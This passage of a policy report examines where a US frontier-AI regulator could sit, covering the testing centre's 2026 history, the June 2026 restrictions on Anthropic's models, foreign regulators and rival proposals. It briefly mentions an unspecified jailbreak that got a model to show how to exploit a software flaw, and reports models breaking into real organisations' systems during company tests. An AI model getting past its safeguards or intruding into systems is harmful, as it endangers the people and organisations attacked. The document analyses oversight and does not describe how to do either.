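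Reporting to the legislature exposes problems but does not solve them. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the NRC also lists staff departures in its weekly reports, so outsiders could follow the loss of senior people as it happened. Congress had the information and could have acted on it.

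A second regulator that answers to someone else is a stronger safeguard, because no single politician can direct both. State banking departments can examine banks whatever the president wants, though studies of rotating examinations show that they are often more lenient than federal examiners. Reactors have no second regulator, because federal law reserves their safety to the NRC. When Oregon's energy department and New York's energy research authority opposed the October 2026 rule on reusing other departments' data, they could only submit comments.

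## Where do the bodies that examine frontier AI sit now?

As of December 2026, the US centre that tests frontier AI has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. When the government forced a developer to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export law and acted through a different part of the Commerce Department. The European Union and South Korea have given legal powers over AI to bodies that also promote it. California and New York rely mainly on what developers report about themselves.

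### The US centre up to June 2026

President Biden's administration created the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Biden's executive order on AI also required companies training the largest models to share some safety test results with the government (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). President Trump repealed that order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the institute was left with voluntary agreements. Its first director resigned soon afterwards.

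In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name, and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In the US Department of Commerce announcement he complained of past "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre kept its testing work, but it also has a promotion mandate. Of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for it in March 2026, the first two were spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. Two others concerned security, and one was tracking competition with China.

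The White House's control over the centre became obvious in April 2026, when Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over as head and lost the job four days later. According to Goldman, unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Transformer attributes the dismissal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. No law sets out the centre's duties or gives its director a fixed term, so the White House did not need cause to dismiss Burns.

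Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions whose developers had weakened or removed the safeguards so testers could see what the model could do.

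The announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days. Staff had to take it down without being told why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. CNN's sources later said the White House had requested the removal because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign (Gold, *'It feels like early COVID'*). The removal did not by itself cancel the agreement, and the testing seems to have continued.

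An early draft of the order would have given the centre a formal mandate. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order could weaken America's lead in AI. The version he signed on 2 June gave much of the work to other officials. It told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

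A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The centre would still test models internally. Gold adds that the centre also had to stop communicating with the public and stay away from meetings with other agencies.

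### What the centre still publishes

The pause was partial. On 23 July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the American models best at hacking completed 28.5. The testers also asked the models to write working attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, but the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

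In late 2024, under its original name, the centre published evaluations of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the headline comparisons in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) give only averages for the leading American models. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is a sensible way to measure a model's maximum capabilities. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on and found that these did not stop it from attempting attacks. Readers therefore learned that a Chinese company's safeguards were weak, but not how well the American ones worked.

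This is roughly what one would expect from an agency that must help American AI win customers abroad. Security concerns could also explain it, since a detailed account of how to get round an American model's safeguards could help attackers. But in a letter to Lutnick in August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre had stopped reporting how far Chinese models repeat propaganda and censor answers (Khanna (2026)). That omission doesn't fit the promotion explanation, because an agency that wanted to make Chinese models look bad would have kept reporting those results.

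Budd, a Republican, had asked the White House in June to let the centre publish again, partly because its reports warned American firms about flaws in Chinese models. The complaint therefore came from both parties, but neither letter required anyone to act.

The centre has since issued guidance on how to test models. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The Associated Press therefore went too far when it said that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre does seem to have stopped publishing reports on particular American models, the kind of report that a safety regulator in the United States would most need to publish.

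### The June 2026 restrictions

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying abilities. Anthropic released Mythos only to selected organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It added extra safeguards to Fable and put it on general sale in June 2026. On 12 June, days after Fable's launch, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

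Lutnick did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the concern involved a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon had raised the problem with the government, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other companies' models could also find. According to the law firm Steptoe, the technique had also, in one case, got the model to show how to exploit a flaw. The centre's public reports were on hold, so outsiders had no official test results to help them judge who was right.

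The legal basis was doubtful too, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving a copy of it, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such use, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

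Anthropic negotiated rather than openly fight the administration. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that a fight could have interfered with the sale. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In return Anthropic agreed, among other things, to let the government test future models before release, to coordinate its launches with officials and to report malicious use. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described American policy on such models as volatile.

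On the day Lutnick partly relented towards Anthropic, OpenAI released its newest models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and no letter was needed. The company said this could not become a permanent arrangement. The informal request had much the same effect as a legal order, but there was nothing to challenge in court.

The centre seems to have had little influence on any of this. It apparently tested Anthropic's model a few days before the order, and someone briefed Fall on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the President, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

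The centre may have mattered more when the restrictions were lifted. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic, and Steptoe reports that the department's own AI lab, presumably the centre, tested the new safety filter that Fable returned with. When Lutnick lifted the restrictions, though, he cited an evaluation by the department's export control bureau (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The bureau had the legal power and the centre had most of the technical knowledge, but people outside both seem to have made the decision.

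This is strong evidence of political dependence, but the result was not lenient. A department whose mission is economic growth took one of the most popular AI products in the world off the market. The theory of competing tasks could allow for this, since it predicts neglect of safety mainly in quiet times, and Washington was not quiet after Mythos. Hostility to Anthropic may explain some of the severity. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. But hostility cannot be the whole explanation, because the government also held up OpenAI's release. Political control mostly caused delay in the bank studies, whereas here it led to a sudden order that the same official reversed 18 days later.

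Nobody knows whether the order made anyone safer. While it lasted, it kept the two models from attackers, but also from companies that were using them to find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable came back with a better filter, but Anthropic might have built one anyway once it knew about the jailbreak. Judging the order would require knowing how many attacks it prevented and how many repairs it delayed, and nobody has published either figure.

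The incidents that companies disclosed from July onwards don't settle the question either. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into real organisations' systems. These accidents happened during the companies' own tests, which the federal centre does not supervise. Even with a secure director and freedom to publish, the centre would have had no authority to inspect the test set-ups or to make a company fix them.

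### Closer to the president

Fall left in July after three months. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him. NIST's director became acting head of the centre as well and still held both posts in November.

In September Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the centre's name changed to match. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name changed between mid-August, when officials and legislators were still using the old one, and early November. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that are nearly word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

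On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States ahead. It reports to him and to Wiles, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Andrew Ferguson helps lead it while also chairing the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue AI companies for deceiving customers or stifling competition. The commission's members lost their protection from dismissal in June.

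The request that CAISSI's staff report informally to a White House office became public a month later. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, relied on two anonymous former officials and did not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request. Nobody has shown that the White House changed any findings, but an informal arrangement like this leaves few records, and outsiders have had trouble getting those that exist. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to give a non-profit group key documents about the government's voluntary testing programme, although the two had reached an agreement in September after a lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

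The events of June give some support to the view that closeness to the President could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. The centre knew a great deal about the models but had little effect, because it was outside the White House, where officials made the decisions. In Britain, the testing institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has more influence in its government than CAISI has in Washington.

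The British institute still publishes results, but the American centre lost much of its freedom to do so, on the administration's instructions, before its staff began reporting to the White House. The centre could now gain influence over decisions while the public learns even less about what its testers find. A larger budget would not make up for that, because Congress, investors and other governments would still have no way to check whether the President's advisers were taking the test results seriously.

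### Testers and enforcers elsewhere

The table compares the American centre with five other bodies as of December 2026.

| Body and where it sits | Duty to promote AI | Who can steer it | Who pays | Power over developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI, in the US Commerce Department | Yes, from the Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary and White House | Congress, by appropriation | None |
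| AI Security Institute, in Britain's technology ministry | Not itself, but its ministry has one | Technology secretary | Ministry's budget | None |
| AI Office, in the European Commission | Yes | The commissioners | EU budget | Can demand information, test models, order changes or withdrawal, and fine |
| Ministry of Science and ICT, South Korea | Yes, in the same law as its powers | Minister and president | National budget | Can investigate, order corrections and impose small fines |
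| Office of Emergency Services, California | No | Governor | State budget | Receives reports; the attorney general can sue |
| New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No, though the department must foster finance | Governor, through the department's head | Charge on large developers | From January 2027, receives reports and can write rules; the attorney general can sue |

The first two bodies only test. The British institute also began in 2023 with "safety" in its name, and changed it to "security" in February 2025. The ministry announced the new name together with an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. The minister in charge of the institute was therefore also seeking to work with one of the companies it tests, much as at the Commerce Department.

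The British institute has fared far better. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that it found and none that the American centre found. UK AISI has also published its own results on the hacking abilities of two leading Chinese models. It has about three times the American centre's staff of roughly 30, and six to eight times the money, depending on what one counts. Yet the two bodies have nearly the same form, as each is a unit of a ministry that wants the industry to grow and has no legal powers. So the American centre's troubles cannot be due to its position alone. How the government of the day treats a dependent body seems to matter at least as much, and a future British government could treat its institute as the White House has treated CAISI.

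A tester without powers also depends on the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI or Anthropic could stop sending models to either institute at any time, so both institutes have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, whatever ministers want.

The European Union's AI Office can compel developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, the Commission alone supervises these developers, and it does so through the Office. The rules for such models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make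 models already on sale before August 2025 comply.

The Office also has to help European AI grow. It supports "AI factories", which give start-ups access to supercomputers, and programmes that encourage European firms to use AI. When the Commission set up the Office in 2024, it put regulation, safety and innovation in separate units under one director, an arrangement much like the US Atomic Energy Commission's after 1961.

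The treaties forbid the EU's commissioners to take instructions from any national government, so no president or prime minister could remove the AI Office's head as the White House removed Burns. But the commissioners are politicians with economic goals of their own. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, partly to help European companies compete. It left the rules for general-purpose models in place and asked for more power for the AI Office. On this evidence, the pressure to promote AI has affected the Commission's rule-making more than its supervision of frontier developers, though that supervision is still too new to judge.

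South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT comes closest to a pure dual-mandate agency. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires it to support AI research, data centres and start-ups, and to regulate the industry. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct or stop a violation. It promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. South Korea also has an AI safety institute, inside a state research laboratory, which tests models but cannot compel anyone to act.

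The power to fine matters little if the fines are tiny. Suppose a developer with yearly sales of $10 billion breaks each of these laws once. The European Commission could fine it up to $300 million. California could seek up to $1 million, or 0.01% of its sales. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is about a minute of the company's sales. The ministry's power to order a company to stop matters far more than its power to fine, but ministers who want Korean AI to succeed may be reluctant to use it on a Korean company.

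In California and New York, one body receives information from developers and another enforces the law. Under a California law in force since January 2026, frontier developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an immediate danger to life, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The Office mostly handles earthquakes and wildfires and has no reason to promote AI. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. California is home to most of the leading developers, but its governor cannot order the attorney general to drop a case, because voters elect the attorney general separately.

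New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has a legal duty to foster the growth of New York's financial industry, so its staff are used to a dual mandate, but that duty does not extend to AI. The attorney general, who is elected, can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

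Neither California nor New York has a body that routinely tests frontier models, so their officials will know mostly what developers choose to notice and report. The states' advantage is that they don't answer to the president. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to curb state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. His administration would need Congress or the courts to stop the reports from reaching state officials.

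## Where could a frontier AI regulator be placed?

In 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and the Treasury proposed several places for a federal regulator of frontier AI, including the Commerce Department, a department with security expertise, a new agency and an industry-funded private body. The plans also differ in whether the regulator could stop a model's release. Congress had enacted none of them by early December.

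### The Commerce Department

The most detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, receive incident reports and license private assessors.

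The heaviest duties fall on developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed assessor and give the assessor access to its records, staff and systems. The assessor would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The assessments would cover models that a company uses only in-house, which no federal body supervises now.

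An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The Secretary could then suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge each order in court, and each order would have to state its basis. Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June explained little and would not have met that requirement. But the limits would apply only to orders based on catastrophic risk, so a Secretary who wanted to avoid them might give another reason for suspending a model.

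Assessors would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if another $1 billion of safeguards could halve the chance of disaster and so cut the expected loss by $5 billion, because the test compares totals without considering whether further precautions are worth their cost. A developer could also offset a danger with an optimistic forecast of benefits. Unless the under secretary's rules are stricter, the safety standard would therefore include part of a promotion mandate.

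The bill does give assessors a reason to be strict. The under secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. An assessor that finds a fault is therefore safer reporting it, whereas a bank supervisor whose reputation suffers when a bank closes has a reason to stay silent. The threat works only if the under secretary is willing to revoke licences, and revoking one would be hard if there were only two or three assessors.

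Supporters like the bill's division of labour. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the bill uses the expertise of private specialists, while the department licenses them and intervenes only in an emergency.

The bill's main weakness is how much it leaves to one politician. The Commerce Secretary, whose department exists to promote growth, would choose the under secretary and decide whether to halt a model. According to the sponsors' summary, no other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the Secretary chose to wait.

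The new office would also start with little support. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position of under secretary in a single line of its definitions. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not be confirmed by the Senate. The bill authorises no appropriation and no special pay for experts. An earlier draft put the existing testing centre in charge and authorised $100 million a year for it, but the new bill does not mention the centre. The under secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which companies the bill covers, but not lower them.

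Even on schedule, the first assessor's report could arrive two years after the bill became law. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers would have a year after the first licence to hire an assessor, and the assessor would have six months to report. The bill would also stop states from imposing similar duties, and its sponsors name California's and New York's laws as targets. Writing about a similar plan, Khan (2026) warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that displacing state laws before the federal system works would leave a period with neither in effect.

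Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, defends placing the regulator in the Commerce Department while accepting that the department leans towards industry. Thomas argues that Commerce already has the testing centre's experts, and that a regulator's attitude will follow the party in power wherever it is placed, now that the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies. This is a good answer to the complaint about political dependence but not to the one about promotion, because Congress can still keep promotion out of a regulator's duties even if it can't protect the regulator's head from dismissal.

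Anthropic privately showed lawmakers its own bill, which leaked in late 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, which summarises a report by Politico, registered evaluators would check developers and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The harm threshold is about the same as in the FRONTIER Act. Neither the department nor any other agency could order a halt to a model. The department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide.

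After Lutnick's letter in June, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. A judge would help protect developers from a rash or vindictive order. But a judge could not make the department bring a case, so the draft does not protect the public from a lenient Secretary.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflects the framework the company published in June. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something tougher that summer, an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release immediately. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write that the draft goes beyond what Anthropic has advocated in public, and that critics doubt anyone would ever use its power to block a model. They add that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the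 draft.

OpenAI's plan, also from June, would strengthen the existing centre and require developers to submit models to it before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan notes that the requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to keep up. Anyone who controlled the centre's budget could weaken the law without amending it. Khan also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

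The government would struggle to hire testers on federal pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. It proposes a laboratory that the Commerce Department would sponsor but an outside organisation would run, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. That would solve the pay problem, but the same scientists would both test models for danger and support exports of American AI. The theory of competing tasks is an argument against combining those jobs.

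### Energy, State or the Pentagon

Transformer reports that discussions in Congress about moving the centre to another department are preliminary. One pending bill calls for a study, but it would cover only moves within the Commerce Department.

The Energy Department has the best technical case for housing the regulator. It runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. Testers need secret knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon to find out whether a model could help someone build one. The State Department's expertise in diplomacy and the Pentagon's in military uses are not much help in deciding whether a company's safeguards work.

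This expertise comes with secrecy. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen (a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency), Tabassi and Duffy point out that a frontier tester will soon produce findings that are themselves security secrets. Its early access to every developer's models would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They warn that secrecy tends to spread when nobody defines its limits, and they want three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings for the developer alone, and classified details. A security department could adopt this system, but its officials would have little to lose by classifying too much.

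The Pentagon also buys AI, and wants powerful models with few restrictions. It has already punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses. A safety office there would answer to the same secretary as the people who buy and use the models. The Pentagon's interest as a buyer could draw effort away from safety as a promotion mandate can, although it isn't one. The Department of Energy has a milder version of the problem because its laboratories use AI for research. Thomas adds that the department has no culture of regulating.

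A large customer has its own reasons to look for faults, and the military tests the weapons it buys. But it would look harder for faults that endanger its own operations than for those that endanger the public. The government could also use the laboratories without moving the regulator there, by giving some of the regulator's staff security clearances and letting them send models to the Department of Energy for weapons-related tests. Khan cautions that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form.

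### A new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with a much wider remit. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. They argue that the United States never properly regulated the businesses AI depends on, such as cloud computing, app stores and the trade in data. They write that a law covering a few frontier developers may be necessary but would not address those problems.

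A new agency could be free of any duty to promote AI, which is its main advantage over Commerce. But its wide remit is a risk. Consumer protection crowded out bank supervision at Britain's former financial regulator, and Carrigan found that American agencies with more programmes perform worse. Privacy complaints would arrive every day and could draw the new agency's attention away from preventing a catastrophe that might never happen. A safety division with its own budget and staff would reduce this problem. A wide remit might also help, because an agency that dealt with hundreds of companies would depend less on the goodwill of five.

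Congress could instead create a commission modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose only task would be licensing frontier models. That would avoid the competition between tasks, but the NRC works too slowly for AI. Its new deadline for deciding on a reactor is 18 months, by which time most AI models are out of date, so an AI licensing agency would need to decide in weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration relies on manufacturers' own employees because it is short of engineers, and an AI agency that could not match industry pay would face the same pressure to rely on developers' employees.

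Thomas calls a new agency the cleanest option but the hardest to get through Congress, and thinks it could take years to set up. *Trump v. Slaughter* has also removed much of the reason for choosing a commission. A commission would still have some value if the law required its members to vote in public and publish their dissents.

### An industry body under public oversight

The idea that gained most support in the summer of 2026 was to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that oversees about 3,500 firms and 620,000 brokers. It writes rules, inspects its members, fines them and can expel them, which usually ends a firm's business. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve FINRA's rules and can rewrite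 them. Members can appeal to the SEC against FINRA's decisions, and then to a court.

The SEC once had less control. Laws passed in 1934 and 1938 let stock exchanges and brokers largely govern themselves, with the SEC ready to intervene. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned". According to the Cato Institute, self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the industry bodies' rules and penalties.

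Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). The federal government would oversee this standards body, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of its funding. The body would set benchmarks for which models count as frontier models, and test those models for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

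Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised it. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told the president that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC. According to the report, which Claims Journal carried, it was unclear how the body would raise money or what the SEC would do. Thomas points out that the SEC knows more than any other agency about overseeing self-regulators, but has neither the technical expertise nor the security clearances to check tests for cyber or biological threats.

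FINRA's record is a reason for caution. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former FINRA head of enforcement who said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy, said at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities disputes, so it may not be neutral, but it based its count on public records of complaints and penalties. Politicians have complained both that FINRA is too powerful and that it is too timid. One Republican made both complaints at a 2023 hearing, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023).

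Graham Steele, a former Treasury official whom Ramzanali and Lenhart quote, argues that self-regulation can be a small part of a wider system but cannot replace it. FINRA enforces laws that Congress has been passing since the 1930s, and a public agency, the SEC, can overrule it. An AI body would have no comparable law to enforce. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing, and expects an AI version without such backing to be weaker still.

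These criticisms show that FINRA is often lenient, but not that a government agency would have been stricter with the same brokers. Nobody has compared the two as carefully as Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal bank examiners. The AI industry has few developers, which is a better reason to doubt that FINRA's design would work there. About 3,500 brokerage firms share ten seats on FINRA's board, so no firm has much influence. If an AI body copied that board, five developers would share the ten seats. FINRA can also expel a small broker without much effect on the market, but an AI body that expelled one developer would lose a fifth of its members.

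Thomas proposes a more detailed design that tries to deal with this. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a candidate would need majority support from both groups. A public agency would supervise the body and could write a rule itself if the body failed to. Thomas also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. They may, but five companies that deal with one another constantly could also learn to be lenient with each other. Nguyen and colleagues worry that public governors might drift towards the industry's view as their own interests change.

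The strongest argument for an industry body is that, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss most regulators but not the board of a private corporation. This protection is only partial, because the president can still put pressure on the public agency that approves the body's rules and budget. But the staff who examine developers would be private employees, which would give them some protection from political interference in individual cases. The body could also pay engineers $1 million a year.

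Courts may limit the power of a private regulator. In a case involving the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Cato Institute argues that the more power a private body has over companies, the more closely the government must supervise it, and that close supervision takes away the speed and independence that made the private body attractive.

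Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, but the administration lost interest in new rules. On 14 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, the president dismissed their calls for regulation, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". With no federal law in place, testing before release still depends on agreements that developers can leave, so they largely regulate themselves at the federal level.

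### How the options compare

| | Under secretary at Commerce | Office at Energy or the Pentagon | New agency | Industry body under the SEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Safety, in a department that promotes growth | Safety, in a department that uses AI | Could be safety alone | Safety, with industry on the board |
| Who can remove its leaders | Commerce Secretary | Department's secretary or the president | Probably the president, at will | Mainly its own board |
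| Who approves its rules | White House reviews important ones | White House reviews important ones | White House reviews important ones | SEC |
| Right to publish | Yearly report on incidents, without names | Weak, because much would be secret | Congress could require it | Undecided |
| Access to models | Guaranteed by law to licensed assessors | Voluntary unless Congress acts | Congress could require it | Voluntary at first, later a condition of sale |
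| Expertise | Near the testing centre, but no special pay | Strong on weapons, weak on regulation | Would have to build it | Could pay industry salaries |

Congress could improve several of these entries without moving the regulator. For example, it could require an office at Commerce to publish named results, or guarantee an industry body access to unreleased models. The mandate is harder to fix while the regulator is inside a department, because the secretary will still have to answer for the department's other goals.

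Any body that tests models before release would need rules against insider trading, wherever it is placed. Better Markets (2026) warned Congress in August that officials and contractors who see a model a month before release could trade shares on what they learn.

### Dividing the work

A regulator of frontier AI has to set standards, test models against them and make companies act on the results. One body could do all three, but several recent proposals divide these tasks. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which MeriTalk described in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write the standards. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check the models before release.

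Testing, standard-setting and enforcement need different skills and different protections. Testing requires highly paid engineers who work closely with developers. The people who set standards need more distance from developers, because a small change in a definition can decide whether a model passes. Enforcement uses the power of the state, so courts will probably insist that a public agency make the final decision. Separating the tasks also keeps a body from having to investigate models that it passed itself.

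Nguyen and colleagues would also separate the funding. No AI company would pay for the standards, but companies would help build shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the tests. The Cato Institute suggests dividing the work by type of danger instead. Private bodies would specialise in cyber or biological risks, each under a public agency that already knows the field, and the existing testing centre would set common minimum standards. Developers might then look for the most lenient body. Loss of control over a model also has no obvious agency to oversee it, because no existing agency specialises in it.

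A second tester helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two testers misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they use the same tools and those tools can't detect the ability, the second tester may add almost nothing. But shared tools also make results easier to compare, so a regulator would want some common tests and some that each tester designs alone.

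Dividing responsibility between bodies can also separate knowledge from the power to act, as it did when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the enforcer to respond in writing to each serious finding by a fixed date. The FRONTIER Act gives an assessor 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but its sponsors' summary mentions no deadline for the Secretary to respond.

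## Who should pay for the regulator?

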